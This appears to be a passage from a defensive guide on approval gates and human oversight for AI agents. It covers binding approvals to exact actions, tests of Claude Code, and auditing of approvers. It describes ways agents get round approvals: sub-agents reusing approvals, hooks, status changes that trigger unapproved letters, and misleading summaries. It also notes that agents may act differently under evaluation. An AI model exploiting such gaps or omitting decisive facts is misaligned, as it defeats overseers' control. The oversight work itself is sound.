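Some of these lines take preparation. Somebody at the shop has to record what a blank delivery date means, because the harness can't infer it. Picking the relevant instruction out of a long conversation is also hard without a model, and a model might pick the wrong one. It is more reliable to give users a separate field for restrictions when they start a task, and to show the whole field in every request.

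Each kind of action that reaches a person needs its own template, so the work stays manageable if there are only a few kinds. On the day described earlier, the shop's approver saw four. Deleting a table would be a fifth.

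## Making sure that what was approved is what runs

An approver can read an accurate request, answer it correctly and still authorise something she never agreed to, because the harness acts after she answers and may reuse her answer later. Preventing this requires binding, a technical link that makes an approval valid for only one exact action. In Claude Code, the link is often just a stored command or pattern, which the harness compares with the text of each new call.

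### An approved commit with an extra file

Wang describes a case with no attacker or misbehaving model. A developer approves the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves selected changes to the project's history. The project has a hook, a script that Git runs before every commit, and this hook selects every changed file. One of those files holds rough notes with an unfinished edit that the developer never meant to save. The agent runs exactly the command that was approved, and the commit includes the notes.

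Wang ran this task 20 times in Claude Code. In nine runs, or 45 percent, the harness accepted the commit command and the commit included the notes, which the developer had not expected. With so few runs, the true rate for this set-up could plausibly be from 26 to 66 percent. In ten other runs, the agent tried to commit only the source file it had worked on, and the harness refused because the command's text differed from the approved one, even though it named fewer files. In the last run, the agent never tried to commit.

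A commit on the developer's own computer is easy to undo, but it becomes irreversible when somebody pushes it to a shared copy, where others can read the notes.

### Other ways an approval can stretch

Wang tested several other mismatches between the approved action and the one that ran:

| Mismatch | Runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| An approved test command read a file that the approval didn't mention | 20 of 20 |
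| A standing permission from an earlier session applied in a new one | 20 of 20 |
| An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 |
| A sub-agent, a helper started by the main agent, used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 |
| The agent reached the network through a tool that had no approval | 0 of 19 |

These numbers come from a working draft of September 2026 that covers one product and one model. Wang set up each environment to make the mismatch possible, for instance by planting the hook, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary projects. The runs weren't fully independent, because each received a summary of an earlier session.

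Wang decided in advance what an approval should cover, without asking users, and the results depend on that decision. Someone who clicks "always allow" may well want the permission to last beyond today, so the 20 of 20 for new sessions partly counts a feature as a failure. The sub-agent result is more worrying, because a user who approves a step for one agent may not know that a different agent will carry it out.

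An approved operation can also change before it runs. Wang cites a concurrent paper by Kumar, *Loopjacking* (2026), which tested products for building agent workflows. In some cases, the approver saw the correct operation, but a change to the workflow's stored state replaced it before it ran. One product, OpenClaw, now reconstructs and rechecks the complete operation immediately before running it. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could edit a queued refund after the approver had said yes.

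### A token with seven fields

Wang's remedy is a token that ties the approval to seven facts:

token = HMAC_k(person, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, any change to the data changes the fingerprint. HMAC combines the fields with a secret key, k, so nobody without the key can make a valid token. When a tool call arrives, the checking software recomputes the token from the call and denies the call if no stored token matches.

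| Field | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Person | One person's approval counting as another's |
| Agent | A sub-agent using the main agent's approval |
| Session | A later conversation using the approval |
| Tool | A different tool running under the approval |
| Arguments | A change to the amount, the recipient or the file |
| Scope | A call outside the approved pattern |
| Expiry | Use after the time limit |

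An earlier version of the token lacked the agent and session fields, so a sub-agent's call would have produced the same token as the main agent's. An expiry time can't replace the session field, because a one-hour limit doesn't stop a new conversation from using the approval ten minutes later.

To test the token, Wang ran the recorded tool calls through the check:

| Mismatch | Without the token | With the token |
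|---|---|---|
| Use by a sub-agent | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Use in a new session | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Extra file in the commit | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Test command reading another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Six live runs, three with a sub-agent and three in a new session, also ended in denials, and none finished its task. For the new sessions, Wang used an invented identifier in place of a real earlier session. Wang didn't test whether the token would allow a legitimate handover to a sub-agent, so a check that refused every sub-agent would have scored just as well.

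The token made almost no difference to the commits because all seven fields were correct. The right agent issued the exact approved command in the right session, and the hook added the notes after the check, while the command was running. The token stopped only one commit, where the agent had appended a harmless second command and the text no longer matched. The replay didn't include the different-program case, but Wang expects the same failure there because the recorded call contains only the command's name.

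Standing permissions weaken the arguments field, which protects only approvals of one complete call. When a user allows every command that starts with `npm run test`, the exact commands don't exist yet, so the token contains a hash of the pattern instead, and any command that fits the pattern passes.

The token also has no field showing whether the approval has already been used. An agent could therefore send the same approved refund several times before the token expires, so a builder should add a single-use number. The prototype keeps its secret key in a file that the agent's account can read. In a real system, that key needs the same confinement as the key to the payment provider.

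Wang proposes catching the extra file by examining the project's hooks and scripts before the user approves anything. Watching for changes after the approval wouldn't have helped, because the hook was there from the start. Analysing scripts is difficult, but a builder can often tie the approval to the result instead. The agent would make the commit in its own copy of the project, and the approver would see the commit's full contents before allowing the push. Git computes each commit's identifier from its content, so the builder can tie the approval to that exact commit. This works only if the action can be staged, which excludes a command that sends data out while it runs, because there is no finished result to approve first.

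### Fixing the item, the evidence and the rules

A guarded commit similarly binds the approval to a finished item. Besides barrier coverage, it has three conditions, on the item, the rules in force and any reuse of an earlier decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or under which policy. Their system therefore writes each decision to a ledger, where it can add entries but never change them. The adapter, which alone holds the key, checks the ledger before it acts.

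The record contains a hash of the approved item, and any later change to the item invalidates the approval. Approvers can also correct the item. If an approver lowers a refund from €640 to €460, the record holds separate hashes of the original, the edit and the result. The software applies the edit before it writes the record, so the agent cannot misread the correction.

The system also keeps the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the software that displayed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recomputed the hashes of 252,386 stored items from public records, and every one matched. This confirms that the storage works, but the public records can't show whether reviewers saw the right evidence.

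The decision must use the policy version and the visible part of the ledger that were set when the transaction started. Otherwise the software might choose the approver under one set of rules and check her authority under another. But a refund requested on Monday can go out on Wednesday under Monday's rules, even if the shop began requiring a second approver on Tuesday. If the shop changed the rule because of a fraud, it should cancel the waiting requests and start them again.

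No surveyed agent product, policy tool or workflow engine meets all the conditions without extra work. GitHub's protected branches, for example, tie an approval to the state of the code but not to a fixed copy of the evidence or a policy version.

### Using an earlier decision again

An approver who answers the same question every day will want the system to reuse her answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this under three conditions: the policy version is the same, the context matches exactly after the software has removed differences such as line endings, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. If all three hold, the system writes a new record for the current action; otherwise, a person decides. The new record must refer to a human decision or a permitted automatic rule, never to another reused approval.

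They tested the matching on public records of past reviews. The last column divides their overall rate of disagreement by the share of reviews skipped:

| Type of decision | Reviews that reuse would skip | Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 0.9% | About 4% |
| Machine-translated passages | 16.8% | About 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | About 38% |

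Reuse saved almost no work on code, and where it saved a lot, it often contradicted the recorded decision. One likely reason is that the matching left out relevant facts. For writing suggestions, it compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself, so two different suggestions could count as the same case. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the third condition was not tested.

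An automatic rule for translations did worse. It skipped review of short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed terminology and structure checks. In about 63 percent of the additional passages it skipped, the human reviewer had made a different decision. Some of those changes may have been stylistic, but the rate is far too high for a rule that publishes without review.

Reusing an earlier approval works poorly for payments. If an agent requests the same amount for the same order and account twice, the second request is more likely to be a duplicate than a new payment that should also be approved.

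### When the service fails after the approval

The system records the decision before the adapter contacts the outside service, so the approval may be valid while the action fails. Bindschaedler and colleagues specify what happens in each case:

| Situation | What the adapter or workflow does |
|---|---|
| No valid approval matches the action | Blocks the action and returns it for review |
| The approval is valid, but the service fails | Retries with the same idempotency key |
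| The action succeeded, but its record is missing | Blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review |

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request. If a service supports such keys, it responds to a repeated request by returning the earlier result without acting again. The adapter derives the key from the hash of the approval record, so every retry under one approval carries the same key. Two legitimate refunds of €480 to the same customer carry different keys because each has its own approval record.

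Whether this prevents a double payment depends on the outside service. If the service ignores the keys or deletes them after a day, a late retry can cause a second payment. The adapter should then check with the provider whether the first payment went through. If the provider can't confirm either way, a person has to find out before anything else is sent.

Retries can also conflict with the expiry time. Suppose an approval expires at 14:30, and the adapter sends the payment at 14:29 but gets no answer. A retry at 16:00 may only return the earlier result, but if the first request never arrived, the retry makes the payment an hour and a half after the approval expired. After the expiry time, the adapter should therefore only check the status of the first attempt. If the payment never happened, the approver can decide again. Her new approval creates a new key, so the adapter must first make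 sure that the old attempt can no longer go through.

### How older systems bind an approval

Infrastructure teams that use Terraform can save a plan, which lists the proposed changes, to a file, approve it, and apply it later. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, says the tool then makes only the changes in that file, even on another machine. Without a saved file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks for approval of that one.

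Terraform also refuses to apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since it created the plan. An answer in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that each version of the record has a serial number, and the number in the plan must match the latest one. A manual change on the cloud provider's website doesn't raise the number, so the check can miss it.

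Terraform doesn't verify who reviewed a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the plan file to the command counts as approval, even for deletions, so an agent that can both create and apply a plan can approve its own work. The company running the agent needs a separate gate that ties a named person's approval to the hash of the file. It should also keep a readable copy of the plan, because in another forum thread, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user could no longer display a plan once Terraform had begun applying it.

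In code review, an approval can lapse when the code changes. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this. On GitHub, an administrator has to turn the setting on. Without it, a developer or an attacker can get a change approved, add something else and merge both.

GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced changes that closed some related gaps. An approval now counts only for the pull request (the proposed change) that the reviewer approved. If the lapse setting is on, the approval also ends when there is a change to the merge base, the point in the project's history where the proposal branches off. GitHub also rejects a merge prepared on someone's own computer if its contents differ from those of the merge GitHub would have made. Because this check compares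 results instead of commands, it could catch an extra file however it was added.

When an approval lapses after every edit, the reviewer has to approve the change again even if the agent has only fixed a spelling mistake. Showing her what has changed since her last review keeps this extra work small.

Payment law has the most precise requirement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment providers to tie a payer's code to the amount and payee she saw, which it calls dynamic linking, and to accept each code only once. The introduction to the rule in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) leaves the technique open, so a provider can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or something similar.

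For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. That wording would allow someone to swap the amounts for two suppliers, since neither the total nor the list of payees would change. A company whose agent pays suppliers in batches should therefore hash every line of the batch.

The same regulation allows standing permissions but limits them. A provider may skip the code for later payments in a series if the amount and payee stay the same. It may also skip the code for payments of up to €30, as long as those made since the last full authentication total at most €100 or number at most five. Payments to trusted payees on a list are exempt too, but the payer must authenticate every change to the list. Builders could put similar limits on an "always allow" button. The trusted list is the riskiest model to copy because it sets no maximum amount.

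The EU is replacing the directive behind this regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

| Practice | What the approval covers | What ends it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved Terraform plan | An exact list of changes | A new version of the recorded state | No check of who approved |
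| Code review with lapsing approvals | One pull request in its current version | A new commit or a changed merge base | An administrator has to turn lapsing on |
| European payment code | The amount and the payee | A change to either, or one use | Separate amounts within a batch |

### One payment with one digit changed

Suppose the shop's approver allows a refund of €480.00 for order 7731. The record combines Wang's seven fields with a policy version, the evidence and a single-use number. All values are invented, and the hashes are shortened from their usual 64 characters. Before the payment goes out, a fault changes the first digit of the amount, making it €980.00.

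| Field | Approval record | Call that arrives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | M. Klein | M. Klein | Yes |
| Agent | complaints-1 | complaints-1 | Yes |
| Session | 5512 | 5512 | Yes |
| Tool | `release_refund` | `release_refund` | Yes |
| Arguments | Order 7731, €480.00, account ending 2907 | Order 7731, €980.00, account ending 2907 | No |
| Hash of the arguments | 7c1e…a4 | 02d9…5f | No |
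| Scope | This call only | This call only | Yes |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Arrives at 14:06 | In time |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Hash of the evidence shown | b83f…10 | b83f…10 | Yes |
| Single-use number | 90417, unused | 90417 | Yes |

The adapter hashes the new arguments and uses the hash to recompute the token. The hash has changed, so the token has too, and no stored approval matches it. The adapter refuses before contacting the payment provider, so no money has moved. It can then show the approver both amounts if the system stored the original values as well as the hashes, since nobody can read an amount from a hash.

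The software has to write the arguments in a standard form before hashing them. Otherwise "€480" and "€480.00" would give different hashes, and the adapter would refuse a correct payment.

The same error would get through under a standing permission for refunds of up to €1,000, because the token would contain a hash of that rule and €980 is within the limit. The error would also get through if the amount was already wrong when the approver saw it, because the record would preserve the wrong amount.

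A hash of the arguments doesn't detect changes to what they refer to. If the arguments contain "the customer's saved account" instead of an account number, and someone changes the saved account after the approval, the money goes to a different account even though the arguments and their hash stay the same. The harness should therefore look up the account number before it builds the request, show it to the approver and include it in the arguments. The adapter must then send the money to that account number without looking it up again.

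## Testing whether the gate works

Even when an approval is bound to every detail of a payment, the gate can fail if an old script has a second key to the bank account or the approver has stopped reading the requests. Normal operation rarely reveals either problem, because nearly all requests are harmless. Anyone evaluating a finished system therefore has to provoke failures on purpose. It makes sense to test the software first, because measuring how carefully people read is of little use while the agent can still bypass them.

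### What to measure

The tests use five measures. The auditor should set a limit for each one before starting, because it is tempting to accept any result afterwards.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Bypassed routes | Routes that produced the effect without a valid approval ÷ routes tried |
| Unsafe approvals | Harmful requests approved ÷ harmful requests shown |
| Legitimate approvals | Harmless requests approved ÷ harmless requests shown |
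| Time per decision | Median time from opening a request to answering it |
| Reversed decisions | Decisions that change when somebody reads the full log ÷ decisions reread |

Unsafe approvals are simply 1 − d, where d is the detection rate.

The table omits the approval rate because that rate alone doesn't show whether approvers catch harmful requests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An approver who reads everything and refuses only those ten approves 99 percent of requests. A colleague who refuses every hundredth request without reading also approves 99 percent, but on average he lets 9.9 of the ten harmful requests through.

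Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. According to its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a low override rate may mean that people are rubber-stamping. It may also mean that the agent is good, so auditors can use these numbers to decide where to look, but can't tell from them alone whether people are reviewing the actions properly.

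The test must count blanket refusal as a failure. An approver who refuses everything makes no unsafe approvals but also stops all the work, and colleagues will soon look for ways to bypass the gate. A system should pass only if it meets both the maximum for unsafe approvals and the minimum for legitimate ones.

### Trying every route

The auditor needs a safe copy of the system with the same harness and permissions, but with keys that work only on test accounts. She should first compare the copy's configuration with the live system's, because a copy with stricter permissions would give falsely reassuring results.

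A script should send the tool calls in the model's place, because the test has to show what happens if a dangerous call arrives, however unlikely that is. A well-behaved model may never make such a call, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

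The script tries to produce each irreversible effect without an approval, using the ordinary tool, any other tool with the same effect, a shell command, a sub-agent and a retry after an error. It should also try indirect routes, because Ji and colleagues found that many harmful changes never reached the automatic reviewer. The auditor then checks the test mailbox or bank account directly, because the harness may report a blocked call while another route delivers the message. The gate fails the test if any route produces the effect without an approval.

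Interruptions need their own attempts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists rules that an auditor can turn into tests:

- The harness never answers a request itself.
- The harness shows its own reason for asking before the agent's words.
- Stopping the agent withdraws every open request, so a late "yes" has no effect.
- After such a stop, the model learns that nobody refused.

The last rule addresses a fault in which a harness answered an open request with "cancel" as it shut down, and the model treated this as a refusal. Four of the five harnesses tested also wait indefinitely for an answer. The auditor should repeat these attempts wherever people can answer requests, including on their phones. One safer design lets people deny a request from a notification on a locked phone, but not approve it.

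### Altering an approved action

Next, the auditor approves a harmless action in the safe copy and changes one detail before it runs. She does this separately for the amount, the recipient, the contents of an attached file, the agent and the session. She also changes data the action refers to, such as a customer's saved account number. The gate should refuse every altered version.

Repeated approvals can also cause trouble. With two requests open, the tester approves the second and checks that only that action ran. She then sends the same approval again, which should trigger no further action.

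The unaltered action has to run exactly once. Without this control, a gate that blocks everything would pass.

### Planting harmful requests

The approvers take part only from this stage. The auditor writes harmful requests that look like real ones, preferably based on past mistakes, and adds them to the normal queue over several weeks. The component that holds the key must refuse to run these requests even if an approver accepts them, and the auditor should confirm this in the safe copy before adding any to the queue. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers took a similar precaution.

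She should also plant unusual requests that are legitimate, such as a large refund the customer is owed. Otherwise approvers may learn to refuse anything odd, and they would score well on the test by doing so.

A perfect score means less than it seems to. If approvers miss a share m of harmful requests, the chance that they catch all of n planted ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 60 planted requests, this chance falls to 5 percent when m is:

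1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If approvers catch all 60 planted requests, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If they miss one of the 60, that upper limit rises to 7.7 percent. When approvers miss none, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of planted requests, so showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 planted requests, all of them caught.

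Larger samples narrow the range. For the testers' detection rate, 143 refusals in 1,053 give a 95 percent interval of roughly 11.6 to 15.8 percent. These intervals account only for chance variation. They don't correct for planted requests that are easier to spot than real ones, and 60 answers from one person are weak evidence about her colleagues.

Small companies will struggle to collect enough answers. If the online shop planted one request a week, it would need more than a year to collect 60 answers. If it planted two a day, it would need only six working weeks, but because the shop has just seven requests a day, more than a fifth of the approver's queue would be planted.

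### Why frequent harm flatters approvers

That share matters because people miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of trials with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

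False alarms also become less common when targets are rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. A test in which half of the requests are harmful may therefore overstate both how often approvers catch harmful requests at work and how often they reject harmless ones.

Suppose the shop handles 1,750 requests a year and one in a hundred is harmful. About one harmful request would get through at a miss rate of 7 percent, and about five at 30 percent. The effect may be smaller for approvals, because finding one fact on a short card is easier than finding a knife in an X-ray image. But an auditor who tests with half the requests harmful should treat the measured miss rate as a best case.

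Planting requests can itself improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, and when every planted display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one.

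A shop that plants only wrong amounts may therefore train its approver to find only wrong amounts. Its test results will also make its protection look better than it is, because the test covers only what she has practised. The auditor should vary the planted harms and keep at least one kind back for an occasional separate test.

Becker and colleagues also cite earlier research in which making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect, so a countdown on the "Approve" button probably can't replace these tests.

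### Fairness and side effects

Planted requests deceive the approvers who receive them, so approvers should know in advance that tests will happen, what the company records and who sees the results, though not when a test will come. There is a precedent in airport security, where many countries require a system that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to attend further training.

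Companies should be slower to judge individual approvers, because each one usually sees too few planted requests. An approver who misses two of ten could have a true miss rate from about 6 to 51 percent. An unclear screen or a long queue may also have caused the misses.

The more dangerous side effect of planted requests is that an approver may mistake a real attack for a test and not report it. Approvers should report every suspicious request, and a contact on duty should be able to say whether it is planted. Planted requests should name invented customers, so that a worried approver doesn't phone a real one. They also add to the workload, and the company has to remove them from its ordinary statistics.

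Having two people check each request avoids the deception, though it costs more. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than adding a second screener, but Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second screeners as mixed.

### Leaving facts out of the summary

Planted requests test whether approvers notice harm that is visible on the screen. To test whether they catch harm that the agent's summary omits, the auditor takes past tasks where the right decision is known and removes one decisive fact from each summary, keeping every sentence true. For the shop's database migration, she would leave out any mention of the deleted backup.

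The rest of the screen stays as it is in production. A reviewer who refuses, asks for the missing fact or finds it in the log counts as having noticed the omission. As with the planted requests, some of the tasks should be legitimate and have complete summaries. This test can run as an announced exercise in the safe copy.

It helps to show a second group the same requests without any summary. If that group decides better, the summary is doing harm. This could well happen, because Kodathala and colleagues found that a simulated approver who believed the agent's text gained nothing from the trusted card they tested.

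Afterwards, someone who doesn't know the first decisions reads the full log and the original instructions and decides again. The reversal rate is the share of decisions that change. The auditor should also calculate it for a random sample of real decisions, including refusals, because a good summary should also keep people from refusing legitimate work.

An approver who sees only the summary can pass the test only by refusing nearly every action or always asking for more information. A bad result in such a system is a reason to change the approval screen rather than retrain the approver.

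### Rehearsing recovery

Finally, the auditor lets a harmful action succeed in the safe copy. She records how long the staff take to notice it and to stop the agent, and how much they restore. Someone other than the builder should respond using the written instructions, since the builder may be away during a real incident.

Staff have to notice and repair errors within the deadlines on the list of effects. If deleted records stay in a bin for 48 hours and staff take three days to notice, they can't in practice recover any of them. The auditor should also try to change the execution log from the agent's account, because staff who can't trust the log won't know what to repair. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both tested recovery procedures and logs that agents can't write to.

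### What law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which governs human oversight, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The July amendment set new dates for these duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for certain uses in areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

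The shop's complaints agent probably isn't high-risk. But Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that general-purpose agents could be classed as high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines if their documentation doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of that category.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can, "as appropriate and proportionate", monitor the system and detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

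Governments also published guidance on agents in 2026. IMDA's framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, regular audits of whether oversight works, and refusal by default when the approval system fails. The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, written for government agencies, includes human review at key stages to verify that outcomes are safe, accurate and reliable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

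An approval based only on the agent's summary would fare differently under each requirement:

| Requirement | Would a summary-only approval meet it? |
|---|---|
| Article 14: monitor the system and detect anomalies | No, if approvers have no other view of its work |
| Article 14: interpret the output correctly | Open; a misleading summary makes this hard, but the text sets no standard for summaries |
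| Article 14: stay aware of automation bias | Open; training might be enough |
| Article 14: override and stop the system | Partly; a "no" overrides one action, but stopping the system needs a separate control |
| IMDA: approval before irreversible actions | Yes |
| IMDA: short requests that make the risk clear | Only if the summary includes the risk |
| Digital Transformation Agency: verify outcomes | Probably not, because the agent's claim can't verify itself |

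The first row gives the strongest objection to summary-only approval. A provider could reply that other staff monitor the system with other tools, and Article 14, which mentions neither logs nor summaries, doesn't require every approver to see the log. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) won't settle the question, because they aren't binding and leave the oversight requirements to later guidelines.

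Singapore's framework could encourage summaries, because IMDA advises short, clear requests instead of long logs or raw data. That is sensible for the screen, but IMDA doesn't specify who should write the requests. In one of the framework's examples, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains a database command to the user in the first person. IMDA also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. A builder can keep requests short by having the harness write them and link each one to the log.

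### An audit of an invented deployment

A recruitment firm uses an agent to sort job applications, send rejection letters and delete old files. Three recruiters approve the letters and deletions in batches. Each recruiter sees a list of names and the agent's summary.

The firm's controls look good on paper. It requires approval before every letter and deletion, records who answered and when, and refuses any request left unanswered for a day. AWS recommends similar controls. The recruiters are trained on automation bias and have a stop button. They approve 96 percent of requests, with a median time of 14 seconds.

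The auditor sets her limits and runs the tests:

| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 routes without approval | No bypass | 1 bypassed | **Fail** |
| 20 altered and 20 unaltered actions | No altered action runs; each unaltered one runs once | 0 altered and 20 unaltered actions ran | Pass |
| 60 harmful requests planted among 4,800 real ones | Miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence | 1 approved; upper limit 7.7% | Pass |
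| 60 unusual but legitimate planted requests | At least 90% approved | 57 approved (95%) | Pass |
| 20 summaries without a decisive fact | At most 10% approved | 15 approved (75%) | **Fail** |
| 20 complete summaries of legitimate actions | At least 90% approved | 19 approved (95%) | Pass |
| Restoring 500 deleted files | All within 24 hours | All restored in 3 hours | Pass |

The agent can bypass the approval gate by marking a vacancy as filled, which makes the recruitment software automatically send a rejection letter to every applicant still waiting. The builder had classed this status change as internal, so it never needed approval. The firm can turn off the automatic letters or require approval for the status change.

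The summaries correctly reported how many applicants had no certificate on file. They left out that the agent had failed to open some attachments, so qualified people were about to be rejected. When a second reader checked the logs for all 40 summaries, she reversed the 15 unsafe approvals and one wrong refusal. Half of these requests were harmful, which probably made the recruiters more alert than usual, so they may do even worse in daily work.

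The planted requests didn't reveal this weakness because they had visible faults, such as a rejection for someone the firm had already hired. To fix the weakness, the harness should list every unopened attachment next to the applicant's name and show the original job requirements above. Both repairs change the software, so the auditor should repeat the alteration test as well as the two tests that failed.
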